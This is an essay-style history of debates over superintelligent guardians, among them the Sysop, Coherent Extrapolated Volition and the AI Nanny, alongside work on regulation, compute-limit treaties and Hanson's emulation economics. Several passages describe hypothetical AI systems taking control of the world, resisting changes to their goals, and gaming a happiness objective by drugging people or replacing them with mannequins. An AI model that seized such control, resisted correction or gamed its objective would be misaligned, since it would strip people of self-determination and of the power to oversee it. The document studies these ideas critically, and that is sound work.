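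Atkins (2001), in *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, replied that the Sysop would force nothing on anyone. People could form governments under it or ignore one another, and he would not call the result libertarian. He said that somebody had to control matter in the end, and that he did not want to spend his life guarding against everyone who could misuse nanotechnology and AI. He asked what stable outcome there was apart from a Sysop or "total death". His denial of coercion holds only for people content to leave others alone. Anyone who wanted to rule a neighbour would meet overwhelming force, which is what "Reason" had said.

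Anders Sandberg gave the most searching reply, in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (Sandberg 2001). An enlightened despot, he wrote, needs accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can get. A machine would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because to supervise a society it would have to handle about as much information as the whole society did. It would then make up a large part of that society and would need watching too. The ruler would also have to keep ahead whenever anything else became more complex, so either growth would have to stop or society would end up spending most of its resources on monitoring itself. The argument resembles Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning, which many Extropians knew well.

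Sandberg also thought some threats might be undecidable, meaning no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. A Sysop would then have to confine people to technologies it understood, or accept some risk. It might even stumble on a fatal danger while searching for threats, and kill people who would have survived had they been free to scatter. He preferred a constantly changing world, in which disasters happened but countermeasures also emerged. "Stable states are dead states," he wrote. He conceded that his alternative was messy and hard to analyse, and thought this unfairly disadvantaged it against ideas that were easy to state.

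Atkins (2001), replying under the same heading, called Sandberg's messy future gambling. He compared the Sysop to the Constitution of the United States, which rules out certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. He thought the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most intelligent being it supervised. It could simulate anything unfamiliar to find out what the thing did, store the result, and send copies of itself wherever people went. Running it would then be a steady overhead, like government or electricity.

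Atkins was right that a guard needs to know less than a planner. The Sysop would only have to learn whether a given act was an attack, not what everyone wanted, and it could often wait until the attack began. His answer on undecidable threats is weaker, because running a simulation shows only what a program has done so far, and a program that has been harmless for a year may not stay harmless. The torture of artificial minds, the case Yudkowsky cared about most, is the hardest because a sufficiently exact simulation of a suffering mind might also suffer.

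The Sysop did not last long. Atkins mentioned in August that the institute had removed nearly all references to it from its website months earlier and now spoke of a "Transition Guide", an AI that would see humanity through the arrival of superintelligence. In December Robert Bradbury complained on the list that under such a scheme people could develop only if an "overlord" granted them favours. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that Bradbury was picturing a tribal chief, who might say no, whereas a friendly machine would be more like a law of physics, which never decides to interfere with a falling rock. He said that a substantial minority of people, including some "Extropian Elders", seemed unable to see this, and that he was tired of fighting human instinct. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote. He dropped it because he found it impossible to explain,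 not because he thought it mistaken. Sandberg's argument about information, however, doesn't depend on the ruler behaving like a chief.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described how a friendly machine could find out what people wanted it to do with the world, and no longer tried to say what it would do. He began with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on A, but in a clear sense he wants B. Yudkowsky called this deeper wish Fred's volition.

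The machine would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, estimating what each person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. Suppose Fred hates Steve and has decided to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If the machine predicted that an older Fred would be horrified by the murder, it would leave it out of his volition. Yudkowsky considered such an estimate less trustworthy when the extrapolated volition is unpredictable (which he called "spread"), contradicts itself ("muddle"), or would be hard to explain to the person as they are now ("distance").

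Then the machine would look for wishes that cohere, considering how strong and settled they were as well as how many people held them. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky expected some coherence because Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, which cancel out, whereas people who love everybody want compatible things, which add up. If humanity wanted nothing coherent, the machine should shut down safely rather than guess. Within two days of writing the essay, he began to doubt the weighting rules because he feared they would make the program too hard to replace.

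Yudkowsky intended people to be able to replace the program. It was only an "initial dynamic", meant to discover what humanity would like to run in its place, which might be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) personally hoped for a machine that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish once people no longer needed it. This machine is recognisably the Sysop, except that it would be temporary. He said he was barred from programming this outcome in.

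Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to build libertarianism, socialism or any other list of good things into the machine. In his 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", he reasoned that programmers are ordinary people with no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and that they are probably wrong about something important. He noted that Americans within living memory had thought it normal to make black passengers sit at the back of the bus, and expected later generations to be appalled by things that seem harmless now. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

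Christian Rovner, a correspondent, made the libertarian objection that Yudkowsky's design let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that he had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, and was no longer sure. He chose a collective process because it could be undone. A machine that started from humanity's joint volition could later give each person a private domain, but starting with private domains could never be reversed. Starting that way would also force the machine to settle hard cases at once, such as that of a six-month-old baby, whose own volition, extrapolated without regard to anyone else's, might not include growing up into a human adult.

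He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the machine. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a safe AI and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They asked themselves what rule they would want an atheist American Jew to follow in their place. They could not tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he wouldn't. They would have to recommend a rule that could correct his deepest errors without specifying what they were, such as extrapolating the wishes of all humanity. In fairness, they would then have to follow the same rule themselves. If every careful team would build the same machine, it would matter much less which team finished first.

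Yudkowsky said he did not know whether careful teams would agree, and his own example gives a reason to doubt it. In his example, terrorists ask for an extrapolation that goes far enough for the whole world to see the truth of Islam. A team that expected more thought to favour its side would want to extrapolate further than its opponents would. The teams would also have to agree on whom to include, since Yudkowsky started from living humans and left them to settle the status of chimpanzees.

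The programmers were not to steer the machine once it was running, though they could switch it off until the final launch. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, up to a total of three definitions. He thought that with more tries, they would be searching for a result they liked. Choosing among three definitions would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

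These limits leave a serious danger. Yudkowsky accepted that if only 20 per cent of people were kind, the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. The Sysop was supposed to make this impossible. By 2004 he preferred to run the risk, with a Last Judge in reserve, because ruling it out in advance would mean programmers deciding for everybody.

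Robin Hanson objected to the whole project in the comments on the 2008 post. He wrote that, however abstract the method, Yudkowsky was still choosing what the machine should value, and that many people would regard an attempt to put it in charge of the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. That is a fair reply to the charge of selfishness, but it still gives the people who receive the shares no say in who divides the pie. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to regulate AI, also criticised the institute for neglecting politics.

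### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's plan needed breakthroughs that nobody knew how to make. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a "mildly superhuman" machine, roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a good superintelligence. He thought it could be built within a couple of decades. It would be connected to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world, and it would control a huge force of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems inside buildings.

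Its makers would give it a fixed set of goals:

- It must not change its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence.
- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It should prevent technologies that would stop it from doing its job.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and should listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions.
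- Within 200 years it must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel anticipated Bostrom's 2019 argument about small groups causing mass destruction. Goertzel worried about what a few hundred gifted, disaffected young scientists could do if they joined forces with terrorists. He also thought nobody could halt the technology, because China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States gave up dangerous research.

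He disliked the conclusion. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies but was no anarchist, because without governments armed gangs would take over. He considered a machine guardian "odious" in the way that government was, and thought it might be necessary for the same reason. He accepted that it would require either something like a world government or one party installing it without asking anybody. To people who feared that the developers would secretly make it obey them, he recommended an open, international and democratic project. He also pointed out that if the developers had a secret password, anyone who wanted it might torture them to get it.

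The expiry date offers limited reassurance, because control would then pass to another machine rather than back to people. Goertzel suggested that if nobody had learned how to make a safe superintelligence by then, people could restart the Nanny. He also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off superintelligence for ever, in the abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel 2012).

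According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, raised a more basic objection. They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel found this implausible because he believed the main difficulty was keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself to become vastly cleverer, and the Nanny would not rewrite itself.

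Whether he was right depends on which part of the problem is hard. In 2004 Yudkowsky had called goal stability relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hard part was specifying a goal that did not accidentally wipe out humanity, as a machine told to make people smile might do by filling the solar system with tiny smiling faces. The Nanny avoids the problem Goertzel feared most, but it still faces the one that most worried Yudkowsky. Its instructions would have to be right the first time, since it would resist changes to them while controlling the world's robots. Goertzel replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after launch, and he admitted that he had no perfect answer to the problem.

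### A kind master is still a master

If these machines worked as planned, they would leave people alone much of the time. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would still be unfree. He takes his account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A dictator who interferes only for people's good still dominates them, because they can do as they like only while he permits it.

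Democratic governments also interfere, with taxes and policing. Sparrow thinks this can be compatible with freedom if power is "hostage to reason", meaning that the government must justify itself in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it when it doesn't, as a last resort by overthrowing it. The literature on superintelligence assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent machine. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

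Pettit's argument explains why the Sysop challenge persuaded so few people. Yudkowsky asked what the machine *would* forbid, rather than what it *could* forbid, which is Pettit's test. When Bradbury complained about favours from an overlord, Yudkowsky answered that Bradbury was wrongly assuming the machine might refuse. On Pettit's account, the certainty of the favour makes no difference if the recipient cannot insist on it.

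Coherent Extrapolated Volition comes closer to passing. It is meant to follow people's interests as they would judge them, and it could end by handing power to an elected legislature. But until then the machine would act on the judgements of idealised people it has modelled, and real people could not contest its findings. Yudkowsky did not even want it to explain its reasoning, because he feared that people would stop thinking for themselves. The Last Judge could refuse to start it but could not recall it afterwards. The AI Nanny would take advice and respect large majorities, which helps, but if it wrongly dismissed the advice, it would face no check for up to 200 years.

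Sparrow's position is weakest when he considers a machine that could never want to harm anyone. He grants that this case strains the republican idea of liberty, but holds that people would still be dominated as long as the machine could harm them if it wanted to. Yudkowsky would say that such a machine is no more a master than gravity is. But the comparison doesn't fit his own design, because he told Fehlinger that the Sysop would decide whether to be a Sysop and could change its mind.

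People can also dominate one another. If one person with a homemade weapon could kill millions, everybody would live at that person's mercy, and removing the guardian would not make them free. Sparrow's remedy is to reconsider whether anyone should research AI at all. This would work only if everyone who could build a superintelligence refrained, and somebody might have to force them to. He accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards the prospect as a threat.

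### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about giving power to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems once it was safe. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

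Rival executives argued the opposite without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should keep control of their future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. Elon Musk repeated his view that people would become like pet Labradors, echoing Minsky's remark.

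Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which might make decisions more efficiently but would not be worth the loss of self-determination. He distinguished governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).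 Axios stood by the report that Amodei disputed.

The two sides were close on the central question. Castro noted that Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Most of the earlier remarks that Mills quoted from Amodei fit his distinction, because they concern particular jobs, such as safety-critical decisions or the supervision of research. One that fits badly comes from a 2024 essay, in which Amodei described an economy where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. He offered this only as one possibility and said the systems' judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

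## Democratic regulation and treaties

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and James Hughes, the sociologist who organised the World Transhumanist Association, wanted elected governments to control advanced AI. Both thought governments would do this only if large public movements pushed them. Yudkowsky considered the idea hopeless in the early 2000s, but two decades later he was campaigning for a treaty stricter than anything Hibbard or Hughes had proposed.

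### Giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to go further than regulation. In *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. He saw only one realistic response, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which were hard to create but would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy. An international ban followed in 1972.

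Joy expected a ban on the new technologies to be harder to verify, because forbidden work would look much like legitimate work and companies would be pursuing it for profit. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He accepted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

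Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI* the following year that the "we" in Joy's proposal did not exist. A humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. Even if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep getting cheaper, and AI would come within reach of disobedient states, then of smaller factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted anyone trying to halt Moore's Law to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since those have few civilian uses.

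He was nearly as dismissive of regulation. He did not believe a law could both guarantee a friendly AI and be objectively verifiable in court. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, since a programmer who doesn't grasp the idea will write code that only looks organised. He expected Congress to choose crude commands in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and the final rules to be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who he thought would be the most likely to make AI safe.

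His own reasoning implied that this protection would not last. He argued in the same work that faster computers would reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, so people who could not make an AI safe would eventually be able to build one. If there were a great surplus of computing power, he thought, humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

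### Who would set the machines' values

Hibbard (2003), responding to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected the most dangerous AIs to run on $5 billion computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. Individual researchers would have the important ideas, and many would want to help everybody, but wealthy organisations would read their papers or buy their work, and governments might seize it. The owners would then decide what the machines valued, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could make governments regulate AI in everyone's interest, with an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution.

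Yudkowsky answered within a day that "there is nothing to fight over". He wanted a machine that could improve its morality as people do and that represented the whole species rather than its owner. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood minds well enough to build such a machine would use the skill for something as "small and mean" as profit or military power. He argued that anyone who understood less would destroy the world by accident, so a fight over the machine's values would be a fight over who got to commit suicide. He was not worried about programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, and said he might write them off as "ordinary politics" even if powerful organisations owned them and they had major social effects.

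Hibbard was right about where people would build AI. In 2026 a few very rich companies train the leading models in enormous data centres and decide how those models should behave. Yudkowsky's belief that deep understanding brings good intentions was the weakest part of his reply, because the physicists of the Manhattan Project understood their subject as well as anyone alive and still built the atomic bomb for a government.

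But Yudkowsky was also right that a superintelligence might not end up with the values its owners asked for. Hibbard protested that he had never called safe AI easy, but he wrote as though the main difficulty was making powerful organisations choose the right values. A regulator would have to prevent the owners of a superintelligence both from losing control of it and from using it against everybody else.

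### The challenge to name one rule

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard compared banning AI, leaving it alone and regulating it. He thought a ban was impossible, because people would want the benefits and nobody could stop outlaw projects. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give a frightened public time to demand action. Goertzel thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how long this transition would take.

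Critics objected that law-abiding projects would fall behind those that ignored the rules. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while the American government could fund a safe AI project on a scale comparable to its $400 billion defence budget. His answer about countries that refused to regulate was weaker. He called this a disturbing problem and hoped that democracies would grow in number and learn to cooperate.

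Yudkowsky then asked for "one specific regulation", detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard warned that he had no experience of law or politics, but he drafted a rule that any machine able to learn and to perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second must start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Under the stricter of his two options for enforcement, only a government project could build such machines. Under the other, the government could also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams, and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

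He also thought about how to catch people who broke the rule. Powerful chips are common, but few factories make them, so manufacturers could build in a device that detected when someone had linked many chips together to work on one problem. The chips would then stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Police could recruit informers among the experts that any serious project would need. Treaties would ban military use of the machines and create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

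Yudkowsky replied in under two hours. He pointed out that a machine could satisfy the rule by drugging people, or by replacing them with "quintillions" of tiny mannequins that looked happy. The machine would seem to work well until it was strong enough to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn to connect happiness with things like family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

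Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but his rule would make the machine care only about the signals it had learned to count as happiness. It might know that the mannequins weren't people and still prefer them.

Hibbard did much better on enforcement. Inspectors can count chips and find large computers, and Yudkowsky's own institute later based a treaty proposal on such inspections. Hibbard's plan could have helped a government identify who was building a powerful machine, though his rule would not have made that machine safe.

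### Democracy's "known bugs"

In the same reply, Yudkowsky wrote that democracy gives people only an illusion of being infallible. He said Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He also said that democracy had "known bugs" that would be fatal in dealing with the singularity, and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. On his website, Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the general public, which reminded him of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

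Yudkowsky was right that no vote can make a bad design safe. But the faulty rule came from a computer scientist's email, not from Congress, so it was a poor example of democratic failure. The error showed how easily an expert can get such a rule wrong, which should have worried the institute as much as anyone. Earlier that month, Yudkowsky had admitted that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. Voters can also remove a government that misuses AI, but they had no such power over the institute.

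### Hibbard's later arguments

Yudkowsky's next plan, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, called for a machine that would act on what humanity would want on reflection. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that it ignored the politics of the period before the machine existed. He doubted that a small institute could build such a machine before Google, IBM or the American military. If one did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist whose work on an encryption device the government had tried to keep secret in the 1970s. Officials later lifted the order against Davida, but they would have far more reason to keep control of a superintelligence.

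Hibbard's best argument was that if Yudkowsky's machine found no coherent wish and shut down as planned, it could not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. People who had followed the advice to stay out of politics would also be badly placed to stop them.

Hibbard was less convincing about Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic can express truths it cannot prove. He inferred that if the institute could prove that its AI would never change its goals, the AI would probably be less capable than humans. But proving one fact about a program does not limit what else the program can do.

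In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. He also asked who except a government could enforce the institute's design if it did not plan to do this.

Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, was more sympathetic. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence but differed about the most likely cause. Hibbard worried most about a machine that knew exactly what its wealthy owners wanted and helped them dominate everyone else. He thought any machine clever enough to threaten humanity could learn human values, and would learn that nearly everybody considers extinction terrible. Muehlhauser replied that a machine could learn human values without any motive to follow them. He compared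 building the first superintelligence with the right motive to making the first atomic bomb explode "in the shape of an elephant".

They also disagreed about whether anyone could slow AI down. Hibbard supported regulation but thought slowing AI was impossible, because businesses, armies and medical researchers had strong reasons to want better AI. Muehlhauser thought it would be very difficult but not impossible. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to change course, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had done when he left the Manhattan Project. Governments might also treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but Muehlhauser feared that this could start an arms race.

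He doubted that the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated subject, though he added that experts might do no better. Hibbard pointed to the successes of the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements, which show that citizens can improve policy without mastering the technical details. But those movements took decades and usually responded to harm that people could already see, so they are less encouraging if takeoff is fast.

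### James Hughes and global regulation

Hughes wanted to combine transhumanism with social democracy, with its welfare state and public control of the economy. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), he tried to persuade libertarian transhumanists that they needed a strong state to get the future they wanted. He argued that no insurance policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, so only governments could guard against it. He also thought regulation would reassure people who might otherwise demand a ban. He wanted national health insurance to pay for genetic enhancement, so that not only the rich could have it, and a guaranteed income for people who lost their jobs to machines.

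He also accused the libertarians of inconsistency. They admired markets because nobody had planned them, but as transhumanists they wanted to replace chance with design. A libertarian could fairly reply that planning changes to one's own body is very different from planning an economy for everyone.

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about the remedy. The ban on biological weapons, which Joy took as his model, had not stopped the Soviet Union from secretly expanding its programme after signing. Hughes argued that a complete ban on dangerous research would also leave law-abiding countries less able to develop vaccines and other defences.

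He wanted international agencies that could monitor laboratories inside every country, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and be designed not to produce dangerous pathogens. He thought AI research needed no recognisable facility, so he proposed surveillance across the world's computer networks. The groups that fight computer viruses would work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to look for "self-willed" programs. A special tax on firms that profited from risky technologies would help pay for research into safer designs and defences.

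On international policy, Hughes was closer to Bostrom than the label "social democrat" suggests, since both were prepared to consider invasive monitoring and military force. Hughes emphasized open societies more, where trade unions and citizens' groups can investigate dangers that a secretive state would hide. He knew the world was far from accepting his plan. Even the United States and Russia had refused to allow each other unrestricted inspections of their nuclear sites. He called for a global movement strong enough to overcome such resistance, but said little about how to create one.

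Hibbard's prediction about AI turned out to be the more accurate of the two. The most capable models are trained in huge data centres, which are much easier to find than small biological laboratories.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. A group of researchers and executives had just proposed a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which he thought was far too little. He also wanted countries to track all sales of the specialised chips. If a data centre broke the agreement, he wrote, countries should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for a worldwide halt at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

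Yudkowsky now supported the kind of policy he had called impossible when Joy proposed it, and he accepted the use of force, as Bostrom and Hughes had. He had given one of his reasons in 2003, when he told Hibbard that the largest computers were dangerous because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce an AI without understanding it. He sees the companies that train today's models in roughly the same way. But after more than twenty years, his institute still had no design that it trusted, and he had given up hope that a small, careful group would build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one.

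### A treaty that counts chips

Specific rules remained scarce long after the 2003 challenge. LessWrong's *regulation and ai risk* notes that several advocates of regulation were vague about the details. One proposal was for review boards like those that oversee medical research.

MIRI's researchers eventually drafted a detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Because they would have little trust in one another, they would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing, safe AI. The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires countries to monitor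 any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip released in 2022.

These rules meet most of Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge. They are specific, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge a machine's values. They also avoid his 2001 objection that no enforceable law could guarantee a friendly AI, because the draft doesn't try to define one. It bans everyone from building a superintelligence until they can do it safely.

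MIRI's threshold for monitoring is surprisingly close to Hibbard's threshold for a dangerous learning machine, at about 16 times higher. Hibbard's was 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 performs at the precision commonly used for training. A group of 16 H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger and more conspicuous group. But Hibbard had expected chips to stop improving at around 10¹² operations a second, a thousandth of what an H100 can do. Any fixed limit could become outdated as quickly as that forecast did.

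In a version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues say that their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. If researchers learned to build the same system with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on computing would protect people much less. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is much harder to enforce than the limit on computing, because developing new ideas takes far less equipment than large training runs. Yudkowsky's earlier warning about the lone hacker therefore also applies to the plan his own side is proposing.

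*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises countries against starting with milder measures, such as preparing to halt AI research later if needed, because the danger may not become any clearer before it is too late. Governments would therefore have to accept the largest restrictions first, which makes the political problem harder. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. Hibbard and Hughes had both said that it would have to come from a public movement.

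As of December 2026, no international treaty limits the size of AI training runs. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times MIRI's proposed limit, but it still allows companies to train such models. Most of what governments and AI companies have agreed to internationally is voluntary.

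## Robin Hanson's market of emulated minds

Hibbard, Hughes and the later Yudkowsky all wanted governments to control who could build advanced machines. Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against a sudden singularity in 1998, thought society could absorb such machines through existing institutions, mainly property, contracts, lending and investment. He worked this out for emulations (also called ems or uploads), each a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. He expected emulations to take nearly all the jobs and earn very little. He advised letting this happen and owning shares when it did.

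### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) started from a guess that intelligence is extremely hard to design. Computers might match the raw power of the brain long before anyone could program them to think as well as a person. Engineers could still copy a brain if they understood how small parts such as cells and synapses behaved and could record the connections between them. He compared this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

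A child takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of an upload could start work at once with all the original's skills. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer, and she agrees because she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan out of its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each one adds a lawyer to the market, so the wage keeps falling until it nears the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then more lawyers are working than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of those working are copies of one person. Only a few uploads need to be willing to be copied for this to happen, as long as there are too many of them to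 agree to keep wages up.

Few people today would work for a bare living, and Hanson accepted that wages would stop falling sooner if people's values stayed the same. He thought selection would change those values. Uploads who refused to make copies at low wages would become a tiny minority, while those who valued life even when it was hard would multiply and pass on their attitudes almost perfectly. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out the most willing candidates, who would be most likely to repay. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them around would eventually run short of money and lose out. Selection would favour those who earned the highest long-term return on all their spending, including spending on new copies and leisure.

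It would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. A copy that ran out of money would lose the computer it ran on, but it might see this as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since other copies would remember everything up to the moment of copying.

Total wealth would rise throughout because all these workers would produce more. People who lived on wages could be ruined, while those with shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer.

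Hanson's guess about the order of events now looks wrong, because companies have built AI systems that do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. His argument about copying still applies, since companies can copy a trained AI model just as cheaply. But Hanson's uploads earn wages and repay loans, whereas the company that owns an AI model today keeps everything the model earns.

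### Accept uploads, or at worst tax them

Hanson expected voters to respond to competition from "machine-people" by demanding a ban on uploading or copying. He thought a ban would only postpone the change, because some country would allow uploads unless a world government or strong treaties prevented it. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few uploads could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, and might fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete. Delay would therefore make the change more sudden and more unequal, and increase the risk of war.

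Hanson wanted governments to allow uploads and help people prepare for them. He thought people should be able to exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds, and lenders should be able to refuse credit to a whole family of copies if one had deliberately defaulted. If voters insisted on more, politicians should tax uploads and compensate those who lost out. Hanson pointed out that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also doubted that governments would manage it well, since they have often missed deals that would benefit everybody.

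Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain therefore describes a possibility and depends on people owning a broad mix of assets. Many people own very little apart from their ability to work, and they could sell part of their future wages only to buyers who did not yet expect those wages to collapse. Most of their support would have to come from the tax that Hanson treated as a last resort.

Hanson's advice on keeping the peace was more original. He asked why short people don't kill all the tall people, and answered that doing so would set a precedent for killing other groups, such as blond people, and that some of short people's best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing uploads to space or the oceans, taxing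 them especially heavily, or treating them as property.

### *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded his 1994 scenario, describing how ems would live, from the cooling pipes in their cities to their marriages. He thought ems might arrive within about a century.

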